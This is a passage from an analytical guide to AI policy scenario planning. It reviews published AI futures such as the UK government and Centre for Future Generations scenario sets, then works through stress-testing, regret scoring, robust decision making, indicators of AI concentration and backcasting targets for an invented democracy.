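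That would be a sensible way to save work, since the uncertainties had barely changed. But separating job losses from adoption created combinations that weren't possible in the 2023 exercise, such as widespread use of AI with few jobs lost. Augmented Growth, the one scenario with entirely new themes, is close to that combination. People stay involved in most tasks, many new jobs appear and the economy booms. The office says it added the scenario to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. That is a good reason, but it is different from having found the scenario through a systematic search.

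The scales improve on pairs of extremes because they include the middling conditions that a matrix leaves out. For example, Slow Burn, a scenario in which AI progress slows, scores 3 for both distribution and global cooperation.

The new set has a gap at the fast end, however. Take-Off is the only scenario in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and it also has weak security, weak cooperation and American control over access. If a policy failed in that scenario, a department couldn't tell whether the speed of progress or the poor security was responsible. A scenario with equally capable AI and good security would separate the two effects. If the office considers that combination implausible, publishing the reason would help the departments that use its scenarios.

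### Four rules for 512 combinations

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published much more of its working in 2025. It began with 25 parameters, of which its lists name 22, that could alter major decisions about AI. It then set aside those it thought acted mainly through other parameters, such as a global recession, and those it thought mostly followed from them, such as job losses. Nine remained, each a yes-or-no question:

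- **Useful agents:** can AI agents reliably do office tasks of more than five steps on their own?
- **Automated research:** can AI make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast?
- **Guardrails:** do the safeguards on closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse?
- **Scalable alignment:** is there a reliable way to make AI share its developer's goals, even when people can no longer judge its work?
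- **Narrow US lead:** is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
- **Clear front-runner:** is one developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors?
- **Open weights:** can anyone download a model trained with more than 10^27 computing operations?
- **Race:** have the American and Chinese governments both launched huge projects to beat each other to a decisive advantage?
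- **Agreement:** have at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, agreed binding limits on developing the most powerful AI?

Yes-or-no answers keep the list manageable but lose a lot of detail. For example, the AI Futures forecasters rushed to publish new dates because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up AI research 1.7-fold, but that speedup would count as a "no" on this list.

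Nine such questions give 512 combinations. The group published four rules for removing some of them, and simple arithmetic gives the number left after each rule.

| Rule | Combination removed | Reason given | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | No automated research and no scalable alignment | Misalignment is a smaller risk when AI is less capable | 384 |
| Race | A race without automated research | AI wouldn't become a high enough security priority | 320 |
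| Front-runner | A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, with no agreement | The two can't both be true | 280 |
| Open-weight | Open weights without adequate guardrails | Cases of misuse matter more for policy | 210 |

The alignment rule fixes two of the nine answers, so it removes a quarter of the 512 combinations, or 128. The race rule removes only 64 more, because the alignment rule has already removed half of the 128 it would otherwise exclude. The front-runner rule fixes three answers and removes an eighth of the remaining 320. The open-weight rule removes a quarter of the remaining 280.

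As printed, the open-weight rule contradicts its explanation. The group says it wanted to keep the cases in which people misuse powerful open-weight models and drop those without large-scale misuse. But it lists the removed pair as open weights with guardrails set to "no", meaning safeguards too weak to prevent large-scale misuse, so the rule would remove the cases the group meant to keep. Setting guardrails to "yes" would fit the explanation better.

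The printed rule probably contains a slip, because it seems to exclude futures like Decentralised Mayhem, one of the published endings. In that ending, a research collective breaks the safeguards on a powerful open-weight model, and hackers use uncensored versions of it for a wave of automated attacks. The printed and corrected rules each leave 210 combinations, but 70 of them differ, so anyone reusing the rules should correct the slip first. Even the corrected rule is imprecise, because the guardrails question covers closed models and biological design tools, and people could misuse an open-weight model however good those safeguards were.

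The front-runner rule has a similar problem. Its explanation defines a narrow American lead as at least a year, the reverse of the definition in the group's table. Under the explanation's wording, an American company well ahead of everyone would satisfy both conditions, so they wouldn't contradict each other. The rule makes more sense under the table's definition, because an American front-runner can't be both more than a year ahead of everyone and less than a year ahead of China. But a Chinese front-runner would satisfy both conditions. The rule therefore removes every world in which a Chinese developer pulls a year ahead without an international agreement, a possibility the invented democracy would want to consider before signing long contracts with American suppliers.

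The other two rules exclude combinations for reasons other than impossibility. The alignment rule drops combinations because they matter less, which oddly leaves alignment solved in every remaining world without automated research. The race rule depends on a political guess. Governments that expect AI to automate research might well start a race years before it does.

The rules removed 302 combinations, and the group used judgement to reduce the remaining 210. They first sorted these into about ten narratives. One narrative, about rivalry between the United States and China, required automated research, a narrow American lead and no agreement. Those three answers appear together in 24 of the 210 combinations. Within each narrative, the group asked whether changing another answer, such as the one about open weights, would make a real difference to decision-makers. If it wouldn't, they merged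 that variation into another scenario.

The number ten was also partly a choice. The group says it had no fixed number in mind but wanted at most ten so as not to overwhelm readers.

Later changes to the scenarios came from outside the procedure. The group invited comments from 20 experts in academia, civil society and government, and excluded anyone with direct ties to industry. It had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to open conflict, but some experts thought a long, tense stand-off was also plausible, so the group wrote both endings. In response to competitive Chinese open-weight models, it then wrote a new ending to its fastest scenario, in which developers are spread more widely around the world. The published set has five scenarios with two endings each.

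### Nine factors on two axes

In *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations presents its scenarios on two axes. Readers choose between fast and gradual progress, and between development under a single dominant actor and development spread across competitors. The Centre says the scenarios are based on more factors than these two.

The two axes keep the information a busy minister most needs to find a relevant scenario. Of the nine questions, the one about automated research corresponds fairly well to the speed axis, and the one about a clear front-runner to the centralisation axis. Sorting the 210 combinations by the answers to those two questions shows roughly how many each cell has to represent.

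| | Clear front-runner | No clear front-runner |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research | 72 | 96 |
| No automated research | 18 | 24 |

The fast cells hold 168 of the remaining combinations, or 80%, although the original 512 were evenly divided. The alignment and race rules removed most of the slower worlds, so the imbalance does not show that fast worlds are more probable. A reader who saw only the two axes would not know this.

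Readers would also miss differences within a cell. Both endings of the Plateau scenario follow gradual, decentralised progress. In A Bright Winter, AI becomes cheap, widely available and fairly safe, and by 2029 people regard it as just another tool. In Decentralised Mayhem, ransomware disables shops and local governments. A policy of relying on open-weight models might do very well in one ending and badly in the other, and their position on the axes wouldn't explain why.

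Speed also takes more than two values in these scenarios. The group's estimates of computing power used for training start from growth of 2.5 times a year in Plateau, 3 in Big AI, 3.25 in both Diplomacy and Arms Race, and 3.5 in Take-Off. Diplomacy and Arms Race differ most obviously in whether states cooperate, which neither axis covers.

The group partly makes up for this by listing each scenario's assumptions. A planner who wants the simplicity of two axes without losing the other seven factors could go further and list all nine answers beside every ending.

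### Letting scores or software choose

Someone still has to choose which combinations to develop, and with enough factors there are too many for anyone to read. Kilian and colleagues tried to base the choice on a survey. They described the future of AI with 14 dimensions, such as how widely AI spreads and how countries compete, and gave each dimension three or four possible conditions. Four dimensions had four conditions and ten had three, which gives 4^4 × 3^10, or 15,116,544, combinations.

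In a survey, experts and other people interested in AI risk rated each condition separately, with 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact. A fast take-off, in which AI goes from human-level to far beyond it within days, had the highest average impact score, 88 out of 100, but a likelihood score of only 45. For the spread of advanced AI, respondents gave 66 to a few leading companies in several countries, 49 to wide availability and 38 to a single laboratory or government programme. The answers date from 2022, so they are better evidence of what people in the field believed then than of what is likely now.

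Kilian and colleagues then paired the conditions, averaged the scores in each pair, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the pairs into four groups with similar scores. The averaging is a serious weakness. In their own example, AGI scores 51 for likelihood and a competitive take-off scores 55, so the pair gets 53. If these are probabilities, 53 is too high, because the chance of both can't be above 51%. Tversky and Kahneman found the same mistake in people's intuitions about stories. More importantly, averaging two separate ratings doesn't show whether the two conditions tend to occur together.

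It is also unclear what, if anything, the consistency check removed. Kilian and colleagues report using 1,120 pairs after removing redundant and inconsistent ones. The paper mentions 47 conditions, but its multiplication implies 46, which can form only 981 pairs across the 14 dimensions.

The four futures run broadly from low to high impact. Balancing Act, at the low end, has weak AI, inward-looking countries and frequent cyberattacks. Emergence, at the high end, has a sudden take-off outside the West during an arms race. Because the algorithm grouped conditions by score, it in effect reduced fourteen dimensions to a single scale of how disruptive AI is. The survey can still help planners decide which factors to include, but to decide which conditions belong together, they would need to ask a different question, such as how likely one condition is if another holds.

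*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) uses software to search directly for a diverse set of scenarios. An analyst describes the starting situation, the actors and their goals, and the possible events and what each requires. The analyst also names the drivers that distinguish one future from another and sets the maximum number of events in a story. The program finds every combination of driver values that an acceptable story can reach within that limit, and returns one story for each. An acceptable story must be consistent, its events must connect, and its actors must have reasons for what they do. It must also change something the organisation cares about and end differently from what the organisation expects.

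In their simplified version of Shell's exercise, the two drivers are whether the oil producers' cartel stays united and whether war breaks out in the Middle East, which gives four possible outcomes. With a limit of three events per story, the program returns two stories. In one, war leads to an embargo by a united cartel, and in the other, the cartel splits and the economy grows in peacetime. The program omits peace with a united cartel because Shell expected it, and war with a divided cartel because no acceptable story reaches that outcome in three events.

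Abdelwahed and colleagues also applied the program to conflicts between six countries, starting from conditions on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, each of which could be at war or at peace, which gives 32,768 combinations. With a limit of five events, the program could reach eight of them. Five pairs went to war in at least one story. Of the 15 pairs, three fought by the start of 2026 (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and all three were among those five.

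The comparison is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers chose the countries after the wars had begun. They present it as an illustration, not an independent test. Some of the stories are also strange. In the one that ends with war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine first asks Iran for support against Russia, so a story can evidently meet every formal criterion without being believable.

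The limit on the number of events is also a judgement about plausibility. The program reaches five outcomes with four events, eight with five, and 11 with seven. In a second case study, on shipping through the Suez Canal, its scenarios included container lines diverting their ships but not the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024, because a stoppage needed more than five events.

None of the case studies concerns AI. For the invented democracy, the analyst would have to list in advance every kind of event that could matter between 2027 and 2050, because the program can't generate new ones. The program might work better for the first three or four years.

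Planners can choose a diverse set of futures without the software. Abdelwahed and colleagues count two futures as different if they differ on any driver, so some of theirs differ only by a single war. A stricter rule would require any two futures to differ on at least two drivers. Five of the ten combinations left in the four-factor example satisfy this rule.

| World | Control | Interests | Open-weight models match the best | Licensing treaty |
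|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dispersed | Narrow | No | No |
| B | Dispersed | Broad | No | Yes |
| C | Concentrated | Narrow | No | Yes |
| D | Concentrated | Broad | No | No |
| E | Dispersed | Broad | Yes | No |

In the original four worlds, international control of AI appeared only alongside broad interests. Here, World C has a treaty that protects a few self-serving firms from competition, and World D has broad interests with no treaty. Comparing the two would help the planners see which of these factors a policy depends on.

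### When two axes are enough

Two axes are enough if no other factor would change the decision. Planners can check this by taking each of the four worlds, changing one extra factor at a time and asking whether the best policy changes. With three extra factors, that takes 12 checks, compared with 32 combinations in a full analysis.

The $100 million of public computing capacity would save the invented democracy $800 million in the concentrated-narrow world (both figures are invented). This assumes that the country has a decent model to run on its computers. If nobody released open-weight models any more, even outdated ones, the capacity might save nothing. If the availability of open-weight models changes the answer in only one world, the planners can write a second version of that world, much as the Centre for Future Generations wrote two endings. If it changes the answer in three or four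 worlds, it should replace one of the axes, or the planners should list all the combinations.

Changing one factor at a time can miss factors that compensate for each other. A chip shortage may do little harm to a country's hospitals while foreign firms sell cheap access to their models, and expensive access may do little harm while the country can buy chips. If both happened together, the hospitals would have no affordable source of AI. Planners should therefore also change factors in pairs wherever one serves as a fallback for the other.

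How many uncertainties to include also depends on how many users the scenarios serve. The British office writes for every government department, and a factor that is irrelevant to the health ministry may be decisive for the defence ministry, so six uncertainties are easy to justify. The invented parliament has one budget to divide and can probably manage with two axes and a few variations.

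## Testing a policy in each world and choosing indicators

In a stress test, planners test each candidate policy in all four worlds, record where it fails, and then revise it, drop it or keep it as a fallback. They also need indicators of which world is emerging so they can tell when to use a fallback.

### Running the test in a workshop

*The Futures Toolkit* describes a stress test that up to 16 people can finish in about two hours. Each group takes one scenario, imagines it has come true, and judges whether each policy is robust, redundant or in need of modification. Groups can't alter their scenario to make a policy look better. The organisers collect the judgements in a grid with a row for each policy and a column for each scenario. A policy that works in every scenario can go ahead, and one that works in none needs rethinking. If a policy works in only some, the group can modify it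 or keep it as a contingency plan.

The Government Office for Science's blank grid for this method, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), replaces "redundant" with "will not work", which is a different fault. In the invented democracy, a licence for AI developers would be redundant in the dispersed-broad world, where liability law already makes suppliers careful. It wouldn't work in the dispersed-narrow world, because criminal gangs would never apply for one. Groups should record which fault they found, since a government can save money by dropping a redundant policy but has to replace one that doesn't work.

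*Policy Stress-testing* (Government Office for Science, 2024) suggests a timetable with 60 minutes for the testing itself, so a group with three policies has 20 minutes for each. The toolkit describes a single workshop as "rough and ready" and warns about groupthink and people defending their favourite policies. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet is similarly concerned about confirmation bias. It advises asking what might break a policy, which outside events should trigger a change, and how to watch for them. Having people test policies they didn't write would also help.

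Planners can also test written rules. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) proposes taking a university's published rules as a whole and imagining AI doing more of a familiar activity in stages. AI first helps people with the work, then does what they delegate to it, and finally replaces them. The aim is to find the stage at which the rules stop working. A ministry could do this for hospital diagnosis in each of the four worlds, although reading the rules wouldn't show whether anyone follows them.

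### How the British government uses its scenarios

The Government Office for Science wants departments to stress-test policies against its 2026 AI scenarios. It also suggests using them to check plans against sudden shocks, prepare contingency plans and provide early warnings. It encourages policy teams to work out what each scenario would mean for their area. The first edition, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, warned that its scenarios might not suit every AI policy question as presented.

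There is little public evidence of what these tests have changed. In the foreword to the 2026 edition, the government's chief scientific adviser writes that officials across government have used the first set to stress-test policies, but she names no department or policy. The toolkit's example is a workshop for the Environment Agency and the environment ministry about making environmental monitoring more resilient. It used four scenarios about wireless technology in 2030, but the toolkit doesn't report what either body did differently afterwards.

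### Scores and regrets

The group has to agree on what a good result is before scoring anything. Convergence Analysis suggests judging an AI strategy by whether it prevents particular catastrophes or leads to a particular kind of success. It also notes that small risks add up. A 1% chance of catastrophe each year comes to about 63% over a century and about 21% over the invented democracy's 23 years. A score should therefore cover the whole period, because a country could look safe in 2050 only because it was very lucky.

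Suppose parliament has already paid for the foreign AI services that its ministries can't do without, and has three packages to choose from for the remaining money:

- **Licensing:** a regulator licenses every frontier developer that wants to sell in the country.
- **Public computing:** the state buys computing capacity on which hospitals, universities and firms can run and adapt open-weight models.
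- **Defences:** the state pays for protection against the misuse of AI, such as fraud, cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10. The number in brackets is the regret, which is how far the package scores below the best package in that world.

| Package | Concentrated-narrow | Concentrated-broad | Dispersed-narrow | Dispersed-broad | Largest regret |
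|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing frontier developers | 6 (0) | 8 (0) | 2 (5) | 3 (6) | 6 |
| Public computing and open models | 5 (1) | 4 (4) | 4 (3) | 9 (0) | 4 |
| Stronger defences against misuse | 4 (2) | 6 (2) | 7 (0) | 7 (2) | 2 |

Licensing does well with only two or three suppliers, because a small regulator can inspect them all. Public computing is best in the dispersed-broad world, which has plenty of good models to run and adapt. In an earlier example, computing capacity saved money only in the concentrated-narrow world, but these scores cover more than savings and the package now includes open models. Defences are best in only one world but never score more than two points below the best option.

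One option is to choose the package whose largest regret is smallest, which here is defences. This rule needs no probabilities. The result is also fairly sturdy, since any single score for defences could fall by two points without public computing overtaking it.

However, adding an option that nobody would choose can change the rule's result. Suppose someone proposes a 20-year exclusive contract with one foreign supplier, which scores 10 in the concentrated-narrow world and 0 in the other three. Nobody would choose it, because its largest regret is 9. But it raises the best score in the concentrated-narrow world from 6 to 10, so the largest regret becomes 6 for defences and 5 for public computing. The rule now favours public computing over defences, although neither package has changed. Planners should therefore agree on a list of serious options before calculating any regrets.

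### What happens when the cabinet relies on a forecast

Suppose an adviser gives the four worlds probabilities of 45%, 35%, 10% and 10%, in the same order as the table. Licensing then averages 0.45 × 6 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.10 × 3 = 6.0. Defences average 5.3 and public computing 4.95, so licensing goes from the worst choice to the best. If each world had a 25% chance instead, defences would average 6.0, public computing 5.5 and licensing 4.75.

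The forecast reverses the result because it assigns only a 20% chance to the worlds where licensing fails. Licensing scores two points higher than defences in both concentrated worlds, five points lower in the dispersed-narrow world and four points lower in the dispersed-broad one. The choice therefore depends almost entirely on the total chance of concentrated control. If the two dispersed worlds are equally likely, licensing has the higher average only when that chance is above about 69%.

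Planners disagree about whether to give worlds probabilities at all, but this threshold is useful to both sides. The cabinet only has to decide whether it is confident that the chance of concentrated control is above 69%, not whether it is 75% or 90%. Wrongly choosing defences loses 0.7 points on average if the true chance is 80%, while wrongly choosing licensing loses 1.25 if it is 50%.

### Robust decision making

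Four worlds and three policies fit in a small table, but larger problems don't. Hua and Belfield's study of European competition law had 486 possible combinations of factors, as Convergence Analysis points out, so they tested the law against each factor separately. That saved work but could miss effects that appear only when factors combine.

Robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, uses computers to test the combinations. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a cycle of four steps:

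1. The people involved in a decision agree on their goals, their options and what they are uncertain about.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time, to see how each plan performs.
3. They search the results statistically for the conditions that best separate success from failure.
4. The group compares the trade-offs, thinks of better plans and goes round again.

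Here each scenario is a set of conditions under which a policy fails, so planners find the scenarios by testing policies. In a two-axis exercise, they write the scenarios first.

Lempert and colleagues describe a Southern California water agency whose 2005 plan relied on 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases running to 2030, and it missed its cost goal in 120 of them. The cases explored different assumptions without ranking them by likelihood, so this result doesn't mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing. Costs were high when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the share of rain reaching the aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If any of these was missing, the plan should have done reasonably well.

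The agency then considered checking the gap between projected supply and demand every five years and acting if it grew too large. Adding these checks to the same plan reduced failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also recycled more water and stored more from wet years. That version failed in 25 cases.

Their other example resembles the reversal in the invented table. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew federal support for terrorism insurance, and two government agencies had estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. The agencies had assumed that after a large attack, Congress would give nothing to uninsured property owners. RAND varied 17 assumptions over thousands of runs and found that almost any other level of compensation reversed the result. Congress renewed the programme. Lempert and colleagues say their analysis contributed significantly to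 the debate, though they are assessing their own work.

These cases of policy use are better documented than the British workshops, but the method takes far more resources. It needs a model that turns assumptions into results, analysts to run it, and several rounds of meetings with the people who will decide. Water planners can start from existing models of rivers and aquifers, but nobody has a tested model of how the number of AI suppliers in 2050 will affect a country's hospital bills.

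*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* nevertheless recommends generating thousands of AI scenarios and looking for policies that do well in nearly all of them. Running one bad model thousands of times would repeat the same error in every run, so it would be safer to use several models that give different results. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, also favours using a variety of models and developing solutions with the people affected. The invented democracy could model something narrow, such as what its hospitals would pay under different contracts, and use a spreadsheet to vary the scores and probabilities for everything else.

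### Preparing a fallback

A fourth package for the invented democracy could be modelled on the water agency's five-year checks. Parliament would fund defences now, draft a licensing law, and switch to licensing if ten or fewer organisations can train a leading AI model at the end of 2030. If switching late scored one point lower than licensing from the start, and parliament always read the signs correctly, the package would score 5, 7, 7 and 7 across the four worlds. Its largest regret would be 2, the same as for defences, and under the adviser's forecast it would average 6.1, slightly more than licensing.

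Parliament won't always read the signs correctly. In the earlier invented example, the planners expected ten or fewer organisations 90% of the time if the world was heading for concentrated control, but also 30% of the time if it wasn't. With those error rates, parliament would sometimes fail to switch when it should, and sometimes switch to licensing in a dispersed world, where late licensing scores only 1 or 2. Under the adviser's forecast, the package's average would fall to about 5.7, below the average for licensing. In the dispersed-broad world, it would average 3.5 points less than the best package. A flexible plan that depends on one unreliable indicator can therefore be worse than a fixed plan.

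### Indicators of who controls AI

A good indicator can be observed early enough to act on, and its likely reading differs between worlds. The table lists candidates for both axes, with recent evidence.

| Indicator | Reading that suggests concentrated control or narrow interests | Reading that suggests dispersed control or broad interests | Recent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag of open-weight models behind the best closed ones | Long and growing | Short and shrinking | China leads in open-weight models (June 2026) |
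| Shares of computing power | A few owners hold most of it | Many owners hold similar shares | A few large companies dominate frontier development (June 2026) |
| Lead of the top developer | A year or more | A few months | Zero to two months among top American companies (2025 estimate) |
| Public bodies that can bind developers | None can enforce a decision that developers oppose | Several do, for the benefit of most people affected | American policy puts growth first and regulates less (June 2026) |
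| Use of AI by large and small firms | The gap widens because of price or refusal to sell | The gap closes | 36% of large UK firms, 14% of very small ones (2025 data) |

The June 2026 readings come from the Government Office for Science and are qualitative. The planners would need to measure their own baselines in 2027 and choose in advance what change would count as a signal. The control indicators currently point in different directions. The office expects a concentrated frontier market, but it also expects many abilities just behind the frontier to become cheap and widely available. The top company's short lead over its rivals is evidence against control by a single developer, but it is consistent with control by three or four.

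The same lag between open-weight and closed models matters more when progress is fast. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) reported that the length of task AI agents can complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a 12-month lag means that the best closed models can do tasks about three times as long as the best open ones can. But the Government Office for Science cites a rise from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which works out at a doubling every three months. At that rate, the same lag means tasks about 16 times as long. The planners should therefore record the difference in ability as well as the number of months.

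A short lag doesn't guarantee dispersed control either. If only four organisations own enough chips to run a leading model, releasing it to everyone doesn't create many new actors. Planners therefore need to read the lag alongside each organisation's share of computing power.

Planners can summarise those shares by squaring each one, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. The result is the number of equal-sized owners that would give the same concentration. In an invented case where four owners hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the world's AI chips, the squares add up to 0.30 and the result is about 3.3. This measures ownership, which can differ from control. A cloud company may rent most of its chips to developers it doesn't control, and a government may be able to commandeer chips it doesn't own.

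### Indicators of whose interests count

Laws and regulators are easy to count, but they can serve either side. The American and Chinese governments have authority over developers in their territory, and the European Commission can enforce competition law against foreign companies that sell in the European Union. None of these powers shows how its holder will use it. Enforcement may also be weak. In the British scenario Augmented Growth, allies agree on safety standards but struggle to confirm that countries comply.

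A more revealing indicator would be how often in the past year a public body forced a frontier developer to delay, change or withdraw a system, and who benefited. The planners could also track the gap between what suppliers charge customers who can't easily leave and what they charge similar customers who can. A growing gap would suggest narrow interests, however many suppliers there were. This gap may be the most useful indicator for a country whose hospitals rent their AI, and those hospitals could supply half of the data.

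The UK government plans to track six kinds of indicator, covering AI's capabilities, its adoption, changes to existing jobs, new jobs, the wider economy, and how AI's effects differ between regions and groups. The specific measures were still under development in January 2026. Its adoption figures can be ambiguous. Small firms may use less AI because suppliers charge them too much, which would suggest narrow interests, or because they have no staff to set it up, which would not be evidence about the suppliers.

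Employment is an even more ambiguous indicator. British job adverts fell by 38% between 2022 and 2025 in occupations highly exposed to AI, and by 21% in less exposed ones. But interest rates rose over the same period and hit many of the same industries, and a detailed Danish study found no measurable effect of AI adoption on earnings or hours. Even if AI caused the fall, that wouldn't show that it was serving narrow interests, because a company might cause job losses by selling excellent AI cheaply to everyone.

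Measures of capability, such as the length of tasks AI can complete, don't help distinguish the four worlds, because AGI arrives in 2036 in all of them. The planners should still watch these measures to check that date. If AGI looked likely to arrive in 2029, they would need to rewrite all four histories.

### Deciding what a reading should change

An indicator is worth tracking if some reading of it would change the decision. Suppose the planners give each world a 25% chance at first, so defences have the highest average score. Finding in 2030 that ten or fewer organisations can train a leading model would raise the chance of concentrated control to 75%, as in the earlier example. That is above the 69% threshold, which leaves out the one-point penalty for switching late. With the penalty included, licensing would average about 4.9 and defences 5.5, so parliament should keep its defences.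 It should switch only if the chance of concentrated control is above about 85%, which would take more than one indicator.

Several indicators together give stronger evidence, but only if they don't all have the same cause. Three independent readings, each three times as likely under concentrated control as under dispersed control, would raise the probability of concentrated control from 50% to about 96%. But a single chip shortage could slow open-weight developers, increase the largest owners' share of computing power and reduce the number of organisations able to train a leading model. If the shortage explained all three readings, they would count for little more than one, and the probability would be nearer 75%. The planners should therefore ask what else could have caused each reading before they combine them.

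They should also agree on the triggers before the figures come in. A minister who has spent three years building up defences will find reasons to doubt figures that support licensing, and the suppliers of those defences will offer more reasons. The law that funds the defences could require a public review in 2030, name the body that collects the figures, and oblige parliament to vote on the licensing bill if the trigger is met.

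## Describing the future a backcast starts from

A backcast starts from a future that parliament wants, unlike a stress test, which checks its policies against futures it can't choose. For the invented democracy, the obvious starting point is the dispersed-broad world of 2050, where 60 organisations run AI systems near the frontier and most major decisions favour most people, but the scenario needs changes before it can serve as a target. It includes things nobody in the country would vote for, such as towns losing their main employers, and details nobody there cares about, such as the year in which larger economies passed a liability law. It also leaves out everything the country's own parliament might do.

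The planners can ask whether the country wants each feature in the description, would put up with it or doesn't mind either way. They then ask why it wants the features it does. Having 60 suppliers, for example, matters mainly because a hospital can leave one that overcharges it. The target should therefore say that hospitals can leave a supplier, and mention the number of suppliers only as far as leaving depends on it.

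### Why "AI benefits everyone" can't be a target

In the concentrated-narrow world, AI saves the country's hospitals $10 billion a year, but they keep only $1 billion of it. A minister could still truthfully say that AI benefits them. If every other customer got a similar deal, AI would benefit everyone, even though this is a world the planners want to avoid.

Nobody can work back from the slogan either. A backcaster has to ask what must be in place by 2045 for the target to hold in 2050, and "AI benefits everyone" is too vague for anything in particular to be missing. A usable condition passes five tests:

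1. Two people with the same records would agree on whether it holds.
2. It would fail in at least one of the worlds the country wants to avoid.
3. It describes a result and leaves the means open.
4. It can hold at the same time as the other conditions.
5. It still makes sense if AI turns out much weaker or much stronger than expected.

The Danish region's energy target was precise enough that simple arithmetic showed wind farms and biogas plants wouldn't meet it. "A regulator with 900 staff" is also precise, but it describes a means. Planners who started from it would work back to recruitment and training, and might never ask whether 300 people with stronger legal powers would do better.

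### Four conditions for 2050

The conditions below restate what the invented democracy wants from the dispersed-broad world. All the thresholds are illustrative.

| Area | What must be true in 2050 | How an auditor would check |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Every hospital, bank and ministry can replace its AI supplier within 90 days, choosing among at least six that different actors control | Have 20 randomly chosen bodies switch, and time them |
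| Accountability | Anyone harmed by an AI system's decision can appeal to an official who has the power to reverse it, and gets a sound answer within 30 days | File 500 test appeals, half of them against decisions known to be wrong, and see whether officials get 90% right |
| Income | The poorest fifth of households have at least 30% more real income than in 2027, and at least the same share of national income | Use tax and benefit records |
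| Safety | Essential services can run for 30 days without AI, and no AI failure or attack has stopped one for more than 48 hours since 2040 | Hold yearly shutdown drills and read the incident records |

The control condition requires at least six actors because the planners defined five or fewer as concentrated. It therefore fails in both concentrated worlds, including the one where an international agency treats its customers well. The planners should check that they intend this. They might, because the agency's customers would have almost no other supplier if its charter broke down. If the planners care only about fair treatment, they should write a condition about prices instead.

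A right of appeal is worthless if officials always uphold the machine's decisions, so the auditors plant errors for the officials to find.

The income condition has two parts because either alone could be met in a bad outcome. A rise of 30% over 23 years is only about 1.1% a year. If AI made the economy ten times larger and the poorest fifth started with 8% of national income, a 30% rise would leave them with about 1% of it. A guaranteed share could still leave them poorer if the economy shrank.

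The safety condition includes drills because a clean record may be luck. If a major failure had a 5% chance each year, there would still be about a 60% chance of going ten years without one.

The future also has to meet all the conditions at once. The dispersed-narrow world, with its dozens of cheap, unchecked models, could meet the condition on control but fail the one on safety.

### Published targets for AI

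The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, described a desirable AI future for a summit in 2019. Its *Introduction to Earth 2045* describes a world in which the United States, Europe and China each have a top-level AI system under human control and together stop anyone else from building a rival. The world economy is ten times larger than in 2019 and inequality is much lower, but job losses have caused serious social problems and AI-assisted attacks have killed people. The institute called its assumptions "not predictions, nor necessarily goals", and asked participants to fill in the gaps in a timeline.

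The most specific part is the Windfall Trust, a fund in which every person on Earth holds one share. AI companies pay into it once their profits pass a very high level. The timeline puts the trust at 1% of GDP in 2034, 5% of global GDP in 2039 and 20% in 2044, but doesn't specify whether these figures refer to the trust's yearly payouts or to its assets. If it paid out 20% of GDP in an economy ten times its 2019 size, each person would receive about twice the average output per person in 2019, assuming no population growth. If it instead held assets worth 20% of GDP and paid out 4% of their value each year, the payouts would be 25 times smaller. A backcaster would have to settle which is meant before working out how much companies must pay in by 2034.

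In 2022 the Future of Life Institute ran a worldbuilding contest with up to $100,000 in prizes. According to its *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams from 44 countries took part. Each team had to describe a 2045 in which AGI had existed for at least five years, the United States, the EU and China had kept an uneasy balance of power, there had been no major wars, and the world was not dystopian. Teams had to submit a timeline with two events and one figure for every year from 2022, two stories about a day in someone's life, an original piece of art or media, and short answers to set questions.

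The ground rules assumed that the world had solved several of its hardest problems. The questions partly made up for this, because entrants had to explain, among other things, how AGI had stayed under control, how the world had avoided arms races, and how much wealth inequality had risen or fallen.

Some answers to precise questions were vague. In the entry *Timeline to 2045*, dw2 (2022) wrote that wealth became more unequal in the 2020s and less so in the 2030s because of "better politics". This doesn't tell us whether wealth is more equal in 2045 than in 2022, or by how much. The entry is much more precise about institutions. A group of 16 democracies forms in 2023, grows to 40 members by 2030 and 90 by 2034, and uses economic sanctions against anyone who evades its rules on AI. A backcaster could work with that, because each enlargement needs a treaty, a date and governments willing to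 sign. Answers were limited to 250 words, so some vagueness was unavoidable.

The contest rules also left open who would control AI. In dw2's world, separate AI systems gradually blend until people speak simply of "the AGI", which local political leaders put to different uses. Core Central, a second-prize entry by seven academics, instead has one central AGI system, according to the Future of Life Institute's notes on a podcast about the winners. "Not dystopian" therefore covers worlds that the invented democracy would want to distinguish.

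In 2025, the Foresight Institute published two pathways set in 2035. One relies on Tool AI, powerful systems that assist people but have little ability to act on their own, and the other follows d/acc. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both after interviewing experts, and the institute worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to turn key milestones into forecasting questions. This makes the pathways easier to check than most visions of a good future.

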